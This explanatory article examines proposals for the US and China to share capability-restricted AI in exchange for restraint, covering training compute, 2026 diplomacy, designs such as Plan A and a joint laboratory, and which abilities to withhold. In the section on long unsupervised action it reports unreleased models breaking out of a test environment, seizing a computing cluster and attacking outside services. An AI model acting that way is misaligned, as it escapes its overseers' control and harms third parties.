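# Sharing capability-restricted AI between rival states instead of building transformative AI separately

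## Background: the AI race between states

Sharing capability-restricted AI is a proposed bargain between rival states. A provider supplies an AI system that lacks certain dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons. In return, the recipient gives up building its own transformative AI. Researchers have sketched several versions of the idea, but no state has adopted one. The versions differ mainly on whether the provider may keep the withheld abilities for itself. The most important states for any such bargain are the United States and China, which are well ahead of everyone else in AI and distrust each other.

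### Making and running a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems at a given time. It is a very large mathematical function that takes in text or other data and predicts what should come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers inside it. Developers start with random weights and feed the model an enormous body of text. They compare its prediction of each next fragment with the real one, then adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of such corrections, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming and much else that nobody coded by hand. Developers then train it further, rewarding useful answers and completed tasks, and teaching it to refuse some requests.

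All this takes compute, meaning chips and the time they run. The usual measure is FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for training is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments

A model with one trillion weights and 20 trillion fragments of training text would therefore need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 9,500 years to train it. Training it in three months would take roughly 40,000 such chips, which together would use as much electricity as a town. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a large training run is difficult to hide and why access to chips matters so much.

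The finished weights are far easier to move. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a consumer drive. Whoever holds the weights can run the model indefinitely without permission and can retrain it, which may undo restrictions that its developer built in. Some developers publish their weights, and these models are called open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own computers and offer only hosted access, in which users send requests and receive answers. The host can monitor the requests, refuse some of them and cut the user off, so a state with hosted access depends on its host.

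Compute still matters after training, because a state with ten times the chips can run about ten times as many copies of the same model.

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the balance of military and economic power between states. There is no agreed test for whether a model qualifies, but governments already treat some models as security matters. Anthropic, an American AI company, withheld its model Mythos from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then spoke of a "protocol" with China to keep such models away from non-state actors. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, so in American statements from that period the term covers both ordinary chatbots and machines smarter than their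 makers.

### Why states race

The clearest motive for racing is fear of what the other side would do with a lead. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a "US National Project" in which the American government races to build advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. The project would have to stay ahead, turn its lead into a decisive advantage over other states and avoid a war along the way. They rate the risks of war and of humans losing control of the system as high. These ratings are judgements, and both writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt. A rival that expects such a project has an obvious reason to start its own, and even a state that does not want to dominate must consider that the other might.

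Racing also works against safety. A state that spends a month checking whether a model behaves as intended loses a month of its lead, while its rival shares the benefit of any disaster avoided. Each state therefore has a reason to take less care, even though both may prefer that both be careful. Mint's *Trump's no 'guardrails' to Xi 'human control'* reports that when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown, they asked for a coordinated one, which fits this incentive. However, a government that thinks an uncontrolled system would hurt it as badly as defeat has grounds to slow down whatever its rival does.

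The laggard's position may also get worse every month. If the leader's AI will one day be able to disarm the laggard, the best time to interfere is before that day. The laggard could sabotage the training run, attack the power supply or even bomb the data centre. In what Barnett and Scher call the "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, the prospect of such attacks keeps AI progress slow. They doubt that this would be stable. Security at the AI projects would have to keep out terrorists while still letting a rival's spies see in. Projects are visible and vulnerable when training takes many thousands of chips, but that could change.

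Historical cases only partly support the argument for striking first. The United States and Israel used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck Iranian centrifuges, which delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly on the atomic bomb. In both cases, the state weighing an attack was the stronger one. A lagging state that attacked a nuclear-armed leader would run a much larger risk, so its incentive to strike is probably weaker than the argument suggests.

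### The rival AI deployment problem

Suppose a state has highly convincing evidence that a rival has a more than 75 per cent chance of being able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and fears the consequences. The researcher Haydn Belfield calls this the "rival AI deployment problem". He considers three responses: acquiescing, reaching an agreement beforehand, or coercing the rival.

A state that acquiesces avoids a fight but leaves every decision to its rival, including how much care to take. Great powers seldom accept that, though Britain gave way to the United States as the leading world power, and the Soviet Union ended without a major war.

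Coercive measures range from sanctions to spying, sabotage and military strikes, and a state can take many of them alone. Against a large and determined rival, they are more likely to delay its AI project than to stop it, and each failure encourages harsher ones.

Belfield describes an agreement, made beforehand, on when and how the rival may use its system. The developer could not deploy the system until it could prove that the system pursues the goals its makers intend, and the parties would also agree on permitted uses. Medical research would raise few objections, but fundamental physics might raise some because it can lead to new weapons. The parties could run a single joint project or monitor each other's national ones. Either way, each must convince the other that it is keeping its word, perhaps through inspections, advance notice of large training runs, or controls that let either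 side stop a run. Belfield thinks agreement may be the least bad response and is unsure whether this commitment problem has a good enough solution.

His scenario is deliberately simplified. A single system arrives suddenly, a state controls it, and the rival knows how close it is. In 2026, by contrast, private companies build the leading models, and abilities improve from one release to the next. Governments will probably not get a clear warning two years ahead. They face the problem gradually and combine different responses. The United States, for example, restricts China's supply of advanced chips, a mild form of coercion, while negotiating with China about AI risks.

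Sharing capability-restricted AI is a type of agreement in which the state that refrains from building transformative AI receives a working system as well as a promise. Supporters think this gives states a reason to sign that a pledge alone would not, while critics think it helps an opponent. The arrangement still involves some coercion, since a recipient that breaks the deal must expect at least to lose access to the system.

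### The gap in late 2026

American companies have the strongest models. The best Chinese models are some months behind, though they include the best open-weight models anywhere. Mint, citing an Al Jazeera analysis, reports that the United States is far ahead in spending and computing power, while China is ahead in research and closing the gap on advanced models.

The gap looks wider in chips. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the Chinese were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending his government's export controls at the time, so his estimate deserves some caution. Those controls allow China to buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip with a licence, but nothing better. Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s while China builds up its own chip industry. President Trump has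 suggested that sales of the stronger Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. This arrangement is already a kind of restricted sharing, in which China gets the older and weaker product and promises no restraint in return.

The size of the US lead over China in AI affects what each side could offer in a bargain. In remarks reported by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, former US National Security Council official Chris McGuire argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. A rival that expects to catch up soon may see no reason to give up building its own transformative AI, whereas one with no hope of catching up would have little to give up.

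### The US-China dialogue of 2026

Official talks on AI risk have produced little so far. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Not much followed until May 2026, when Xi and Trump met in Beijing and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Officials held the first session in September as part of the trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

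Xi's visit to Washington later that month gave the talks a name, the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and added a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced both, with the dialogue to cover risks and benefits and meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The White House did not say what would count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such events, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

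Trump rejected cooperation beyond talks. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters on 26 September, according to Reuters' *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026). He also said that China wanted to stop American progress. Three days later he ruled out a joint venture, saying it would give away secrets, according to MyJoyOnline's *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the dialogue itself must not drift toward global governance. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes him as rejecting "a globalist scheme of control".

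China's position sounds warmer than that of the United States. Global Times' *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) reports that Xi said at the White House that the two countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, and that they should draw on their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other. He did not offer to stop building anything. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that his foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Both countries' positions are what one would expect when the country that is ahead has secrets to protect and the country that is behind gains from openness.

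The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, a change of tone from September. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would begin.

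Bessent also reported an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains it. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. KJZZ and VOA describe a conversation between the leaders but do not mention a separate working session of the dialogue or the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had expected.

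On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department placed further limits on China's use of advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

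## What a shared, restricted AI is and the forms it could take

An arrangement between rival states counts as sharing capability-restricted AI if it meets three conditions:

1. The recipient can use an AI system that it did not build alone.
2. The system's makers have deliberately left out, removed or blocked some of its abilities.
3. In return, the recipient gives up building transformative AI independently.

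Several better-known proposals meet one or two of these conditions but not all three.

Without the restriction, the arrangement becomes a joint frontier laboratory, where rivals pool their researchers and money to build the strongest system they can, and both use it. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes such a laboratory.

Without the sharing, the arrangement is a halt. States agree to stop AI development at some point, and each gets only the other's restraint in return. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that caps training runs while keeping today's safe systems in use. IFP, an American think tank, recommends a milder version, in which the US government would use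 its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways of verifying them.

Sharing AI without a promise to stop building transformative AI is just aid or ordinary export. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis write that a leading state could share the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, or the profits. Only access and profits suit a bargain over restraint, since chips and training expertise would help the recipient build its own system. They also note that a provider could make access conditional on common safety standards. This is close to the arrangement defined here, but a country can adopt a safety standard and keep building transformative AI.

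### Who goes without, and what they lose

Suppose the shared system cannot help anyone design a pathogen. Under a symmetric restriction, the provider is also barred from having an AI with that ability, even in its military laboratories. Under an asymmetric restriction, the provider keeps a version that has it. The recipient may receive the same product in both cases, so it would have to inspect the provider, not just use the system, to find out which restriction applies.

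Whether a deal is symmetric or asymmetric largely decides who would sign it. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of one of the designs below, argues that terms letting China reach the frontier would attract Beijing but are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. It adds that a deal preserving a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment". Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. Someone who holds that view could accept an asymmetric deal but probably not a symmetric one.

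Restricting both states' AI in the same way can still leave one side much stronger. If the two have identical systems but one has far more chips, that state could run far more copies to work as engineers, analysts and hackers.

One kind of restriction, a capability ceiling, limits how capable a system may be overall. Negotiators can define it as a maximum score on agreed tests or, more crudely, as a maximum amount of training compute. A compute limit is easy to write down, but it becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would after three years achieve what had once taken 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The limit therefore has to fall over time to keep capabilities constant. A ceiling also deprives the recipient of useful abilities along with dangerous ones, because a less capable model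 is worse at medicine as well as at weapons.

Selective removal takes out particular abilities and leaves the rest. It preserves more of the system's value, which should make the offer more attractive, but it requires the parties to agree on which abilities to remove and to trust that they stay removed.

A state can combine these options in any way. A capability ceiling may apply to both states, or the provider may keep this year's model and give its rival last year's. One or both states may also give up AI help with pathogens.

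### Access in return for restraint

The most detailed offer to states outside a project comes from *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by the research group Forethought. Forethought published it in January 2026 as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. It proposes that a coalition of democracies, led by the United States, build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The coalition would then develop superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. Forethought calls the proposed project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international satellite organisation founded in 1964.

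The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. Other countries could buy in later, and the plan encourages China to do so. A country that stays out can still be "in good standing" if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's permission and has not launched cyber attacks or other aggression against members. That compute threshold is about eight times the compute of the illustrative trillion-weight model described earlier, so a country in good standing could keep a sizeable AI industry of its own.

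In return it would receive:

- cheap hosted access to the models that the project chooses to open to outsiders
- the right to trade in AI-related products
- a share of the project's equity, and so of its profits
- commitments that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty
- a fair share of "newly-valuable resources"

Countries that refuse lose all AI-related trade, so the offer is partly a threat. The threat grows as AI spreads through the economy.

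China would get a little under 1 per cent of the equity. The plan reserves 10 per cent for all countries in good standing, half divided equally between countries and half by population, and China has about a sixth of the world's people. It could buy more by joining, but it would not gain much control. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to carry ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The founders would together hold 67 per cent of the votes, so they could pass anything without outside support. Major decisions include whether a non-member is in good standing, so a non-member that had given up its own frontier programme could lose its access without having a say.

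The draft treaty restricts members more than the project itself. It requires all the project's models to be unable to help rogue actors with catastrophic plans, such as making novel bioweapons, and this selective removal would bind the provider too. But the ability to do AI research matters most to the balance of power. A member that wants to train its own model above the threshold must accept oversight showing that the model cannot meaningfully automate that research, while the project faces no such limit and intends to build superintelligence.

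The recipient's protection against that superintelligence would be promises about how the provider will behave. The draft also calls for constraining the AI's values so that it is not loyal to any single country or person, and for splitting its encrypted weights among the founders. These measures mainly protect the founders from the United States, and a rival outside the project could not be sure that they would protect it too.

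### The previous generation of models

A simpler way to restrict the shared AI's capabilities is to share an old system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) ends with three short stories about possible futures. In one, an American company working with the US government develops an AI that can do almost all human remote work. The United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China fears the Americans will use the system to improve AI very rapidly, and threatens war if development continues.

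To avoid the war, the United States and China make a deal under which China verifies that American AI development is moving slowly. China needs little inspection in return because it has few chips. Scher and Thiergart add that the deal might include benefits for China, such as access to the previous generation of models or a direct share of American economic growth. They offer this as a plausible story and do not work out the terms.

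Each side accepts a different kind of limit here. The United States agrees to move slowly and keeps its best model, while China may use only the previous one. The story does not explicitly state that China promises to stop building, perhaps because China has too few chips to build much. The deal would need such a promise to meet the definition.

Sharing only the previous generation of models also delays the spread of dangerous abilities without preventing it. If this year's model can help a novice make a pathogen, next year's handover would pass on that ability unless the provider removed it. A provider that wants to limit the spread of weapons as well as keep its lead would need to combine the delay with selective removal.

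Sharing the previous generation of models helps the rival only if the leader's advantage is longer than the age of those models. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical essay on the AI Futures Project's plan, puts the American lead in model quality at perhaps eight months. If the shared models were six months old, China would gain about two months on its own best models, but if they were ten months old, it would gain nothing. The design therefore suits a leader that is far ahead, as in the story, but not the situation in 2026.

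### One ceiling that rises for both sides

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) comes closest to a symmetric restriction. The project is a small group of forecasters led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Plan A is a year-by-year scenario of what the group thinks governments should do, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group does not expect this to happen. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo, put the odds of something like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent.

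According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two countries begin by declaring their chips and pausing all new training. After long negotiations, they let training resume on condition that frontier companies publish their algorithms and provide access to their models. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that existing companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba then train models in data centres that both governments monitor. The two countries cap how capable the models may be and raise the cap at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the best human experts, then spend years using those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

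Plan A is a looser form of shared system. The United States and China would each have several systems, built by their own companies, but would share the knowledge of how to build them and access to the finished products. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes the central rule: "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research." Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that there would be no single global regulator, and that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked. Each state would give up the freedom to build in secret or above the ceiling. The plan would still replace independent development of transformative AI, because neither side could go further without the other.

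*AI 2040 Plan A* proposes sharing algorithms but advises against publishing frontier weights. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the plan's two reasons. First, a hidden project could use published weights to speed up its own research, and in the plan's default forecast, going from AI that outperforms top experts to superintelligence takes only two months. Second, developers can train a closed model to refuse certain requests, whereas anyone can easily strip such safeguards from an open one. The purpose of these refusals is partly to stop terrorists and partly to limit what countries can do.

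Plan A combines its ceiling on AI capabilities with the removal of specific abilities. *Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a rule that AIs the participating states release publicly "should be bad at AI research", while enormous numbers of AI systems do AI safety research inside the monitored data centres. The United States and China face the same limits, but the public gets a version without that ability. Smaller countries may be in the same position as the public. Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. For them, the arrangement looks more like Forethought's offer than a partnership.

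Someone also has to decide how capable the shared AI may be. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds in 2031 that it may be able to build an AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators would allow it, but American regulators want a ban because a model that picks up new abilities after release makes earlier safety tests useless. The US president telephones Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is only half an agreement, since states sign treaties to get something more predictable than bargaining and threats. In a published reply, the AI Futures Project says it debated how much structure to impose and still considers its version better than the status quo. Kokotajlo expects the deal to work less like a treaty than like the constant staff contact between Washington and Moscow during the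 Second World War.

The objection is serious for any symmetric ceiling. Two parties with equal votes and opposed interests will sometimes deadlock, and if they can't agree to raise the ceiling, development halts, which the AI Futures Project wants to avoid. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) lists the alternatives the group considered: racing ahead, spending the American lead on caution, sabotaging China's projects, and a full shutdown called Plan S. The group has some sympathy for the shutdown but expects such a treaty to collapse within a decade or so and set off a more dangerous race. However, its preferred version of Plan S would stop progress for several years and then resume it, which is close to Plan A with a longer pause.

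Plan A would also cap the number of robots each country may make, and equality is hard to define for robots too. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a broadly favourable review, predicts that this cap would be the hardest part to negotiate because no formula would seem obviously fair to both countries.

In the scenario, nothing important happens until the two countries reach a deal. Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about that order. He told Lawfare in August 2026 that he may regret it, and that serious American regulation at home would make a deal with China more likely. The leading country would then restrict itself first and invite its rival to match it.

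### A system built together

Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory after rejecting two other ideas. The first is disarmament, which they think works better for nuclear weapons than for AI. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on hospitals, but a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up the cures and economic growth it might bring. The second is exchanging models. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leading state could let its rival catch up at once, but a state could also build a better model in secret and hand over an inferior one.

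This second objection applies fully to asymmetric designs. The provider of a restricted AI openly shares an inferior system, but the recipient still has to wonder how inferior it is.

One proposal is to merge leading American and Chinese laboratories into a single laboratory, given the example name "OpenSeek". Both governments would channel their AI investment into it, and it would have the best researchers and the most compute in the world. The laboratory would produce one base model and then train it further into two versions, one suited to each country's politics and values. The two states would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally.

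The proposal does not ban national projects. It relies on the joint laboratory being so far ahead that neither side need fear missing out, because a state that uses the laboratory's products is at the frontier as long as the laboratory is. It is doubtful, though, that two governments would put all their best people into the laboratory.

A restriction would undermine that logic. If the laboratory deliberately built a weaker system than it could, both states would know that a better one was possible, and their own researchers would know roughly how to build it. The parties would then need an explicit ban on national projects and a way of checking compliance, neither of which the original proposal requires. They would also have to rethink the two national versions, because a state that can retrain the base model might be able to restore the capabilities the laboratory removed.

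Unlike the other designs, a restricted joint system makes each state both provider and recipient, so neither has to take the other's word about what the original model could do. But it would expose each side's methods to the other, which was Trump's objection when he ruled out a joint venture with China.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

A freely downloadable model is shared and may come with restrictions, but its developer asks for nothing in return. A recipient can use it as a starting point for its own transformative AI and can remove any restrictions. A treaty could in principle name an open-weight model as the common system and forbid anything stronger, but this would meet the definition only if the missing abilities were very hard to restore.

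The definition also excludes a weakened model sold to a rival that promises nothing in return. The sale might slow the rival down if its companies came to rely on the import and stopped investing in their own models. It might equally speed the rival up through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. American sales of second-tier chips to China raise the same question. Either way, a state that has only lost interest in building transformative AI can change its mind without breaking any agreement.

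A joint system for medicine alone is harder to classify. It qualifies if both states promise to stop developing their own general-purpose AI, though medical research might be a small benefit compared with what they give up. Otherwise, the project is ordinary scientific cooperation. The system's abilities must also be technically limited. A model trained only to predict the shapes of proteins meets this condition because it lacks other abilities. A general-purpose model under a contract that allows only medical use still has all its abilities. The contract restricts only conduct, so the arrangement falls outside the definition unless a technical barrier also enforces the limit.

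Most countries could not build transformative AI. Under proposals from Forethought and the AI Futures Project, such a country would get access in exchange for restraint. It would give up very little, so the arrangement would be closer to aid with conditions. Promising restraint is a major concession only for a state that has a real chance of building the technology, which in 2026 means China and the United States above all.

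The table compares the designs, including a restricted version of the joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib do not themselves propose.

| Design | Who builds | Who holds the weights | Who is restricted | What the recipient gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access for restraint (Forethought) | Companies under contract to a US-led coalition | The founding members, each with an encrypted part | Mainly outsiders; the coalition goes on to superintelligence | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission, and aggression against members |
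| Previous-generation access (Scher and Thiergart) | The leader | Not specified; the leader, if access is hosted | The recipient in level, the leader in speed | Not specified; a promise to stop building would have to be added |
| One rising ceiling (AI Futures Project) | Each country's own companies | Those companies, in monitored data centres | The United States and China equally; public models also lack skill at AI research | Secret research and any system above the ceiling |
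| Unrestricted joint laboratory (Goldstein and Salib) | Both states together | Not specified; each state has its own version | Nobody | Nothing formally, though both governments put their AI investment into the laboratory |
| Restricted joint laboratory | Both states together | Open to negotiation; sole possession would make retraining easier | Both states equally | National projects to build anything stronger |

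## Which capabilities would be withheld

The designs proposed so far name only two abilities to remove: help with making biological weapons and skill at AI research. Negotiators would also have to consider chemical and nuclear weapons, hacking, acting for long periods without supervision, military planning and intelligence, and mass surveillance and persuasion. All of these abilities are dual-use, so removing any of them to prevent harm would also deprive the recipient of its useful applications.

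### Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

Both rivals want to keep these weapons from terrorists, criminals and small hostile states. An engineered virus would spread across borders, and threats of retaliation do not deter people who are willing to die. IFP reports that current models can design working viral genomes and significantly outperform human virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. It adds that some of these fields may favour the attacker, because defences would not be ready in time.

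The United States and China would give up little military power by accepting this restriction. Both already have nuclear weapons and chemists who understand nerve agents, so an AI that explained how to make such weapons would mainly help others. The restriction matters less for nuclear weapons than for biological ones, because the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, while the materials for biological weapons are cheap.

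The restriction would also do the most harm to biology. A model that cannot reason about how viruses infect cells is little help in designing vaccines or the many gene therapies that use modified viruses to carry DNA into patients. Chemistry has a similar problem, because some common pesticides are closely related to nerve agents.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) considers binding agreements unlikely for now, but he would like the two countries to share ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens. He warns that working out how to test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it. He thinks a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth sharing, even with an adversary.

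Either state might still suspect the other of keeping an unrestricted model in a military laboratory, much as the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons.

### Offensive cyber operations

The United States and China both want to keep hacking tools from criminals, which was the purpose of the "protocol" that Bessent suggested for models like Mythos. Each also wants to keep these tools from the other, because a state that can break into its rival's power grid or defence ministry has a military advantage.

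Removing the ability to find software flaws would seriously weaken civilian security because defenders must find a flaw before they can fix it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports on an August letter whose signatories expected more numerous and more complicated AI-assisted attacks within months, but also said that AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. A recipient without the ability would depend on its rival to protect its networks, and no major power is likely to accept that while the provider keeps the ability.

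AI companies already restrict who may use some capabilities. When OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, it initially limited the strongest cyber features to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Restricting access works less well between rival states, because each trusts its own intelligence agencies but not the other's.

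### Long unsupervised action

An AI agent that works for days without supervision can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. According to IFP, in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains from an AI that nobody controls. Sheehan lists the ability to evade human control, along with new pathogens, as a subject for shared testing.

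Much of the value of AI agents comes from their ability to work alone. An agent that has to stop for approval every hour cannot run a software project overnight. A state with millions of agents that work alone would also have a large advantage in weapons design and espionage, so each rival has a reason to want the other's agents closely supervised.

A limit set in hours would soon become very restrictive. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. They measure length by how long a task takes a skilled person. Negotiators would probably do better to let agents work for long periods and require that they stay under human control, though control is harder to test than a time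 limit.

### Military planning, surveillance and persuasion

Military planning and intelligence work are the clearest examples of abilities that each rival would want to keep from the other. An AI can sort satellite images, translate intercepted messages and plan how to move an army's supplies. Terrorists would gain less from these abilities because they have few satellites and no army. The abilities are hard to withhold, however, because a model that is good at routing goods for a supermarket chain is also good at routing ammunition. Developers could stop a model from discussing a military campaign, but military planners would still find it useful unless the developers also removed much of its general reasoning.

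Mass surveillance is different because it mainly harms the recipient's own citizens. AI can read and summarise a whole population's messages, a job that once needed an enormous staff. A government that wants this ability will not ask its provider to remove it, though the provider may object to it on principle. Sheehan notes that China's early AI regulations focused on controlling how AI creates and spreads information online. Beijing would therefore probably see such a restriction as interference. The same skills help banks detect fraud and let researchers search large archives.

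Removing surveillance skills from the models may achieve little if governments can read everything that passes through them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A would give governments physical access to most AI traffic, in readable form, to check compliance. The AI Futures Project replied that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives it considered, except a full shutdown, and that Plan A would still work with much more private use.

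An AI's ability to persuade people worries both the recipient and the provider. A recipient whose citizens consult a rival's AI every day has reason to fear that it will influence their politics, and the provider may fear that the recipient will use the system for propaganda abroad. But teaching and public health campaigns also depend on persuasion.

### What rivals can agree on

The two states can most easily agree to withhold a capability when the danger comes from third parties. If both give up AI help with pathogens, each becomes safer and neither gains an advantage over the other. The provider therefore loses little by accepting the same restriction.

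In military planning and state hacking, any ability one side gives up is an advantage for its rival. Restricting both sides equally may still affect them unequally, since a state with many skilled human hackers loses less when both give up AI hackers. For these abilities, the balance of power largely depends on whether the restriction is symmetric or asymmetric.

The two governments could agree fairly soon to keep certain AI capabilities from terrorists. But either could fully honour that agreement and still gain a decisive military advantage.

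### Automated AI research

Automated AI research means using AI to write the code, run the experiments and choose the ideas that lead to better AI. This capability would be withheld because a recipient could use it to help build the system it had promised not to build. A recipient that succeeded could then gain every other withheld capability, so the other restrictions depend on this one.

AI already speeds up AI research considerably. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by a combined index of test scores, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian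 Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but could not explain why it lasted. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from Anthropic's own AI.

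If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have increased the researchers' output by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains this with a simple model. A system's capability depends on its effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the algorithms

The growth rates of the two factors add up. Suppose each used to provide half the growth, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. To double the total, the algorithms must then improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Better algorithms in turn require both labour and compute for experiments, and if these matter equally:

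speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

With the same number of chips, going two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic's staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive. The two figures are close, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and different assumptions would change Cotra's result.

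A cheating recipient might hide a project with a tenth of the usual chips but use the shared AI to multiply its labour by ten. By the same formula, that project would improve its algorithms as fast as a full-sized project without AI help, because √(10 × 0.1) = 1. With hosted access, the extra labour would run on the provider's chips, so the provider would have some chance of noticing. A recipient with the weights would avoid that scrutiny but would have to run the AI on some of its own chips.

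The recipient also has reason to worry about the provider. If a leader that is eight months ahead doubles its pace while the laggard continues at the old one, the lead grows to 20 months after a year, measured at the old pace. A laggard that gave up its own programme and accepted a restriction on AI research that did not apply equally to the leader would probably fall further behind every month.

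METR concluded that Anthropic's models cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by themselves, according to a statement by company co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, partly because, in McCandlish's words, it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If the company will not share this knowledge with its American competitors, the US government is unlikely to share it with China.

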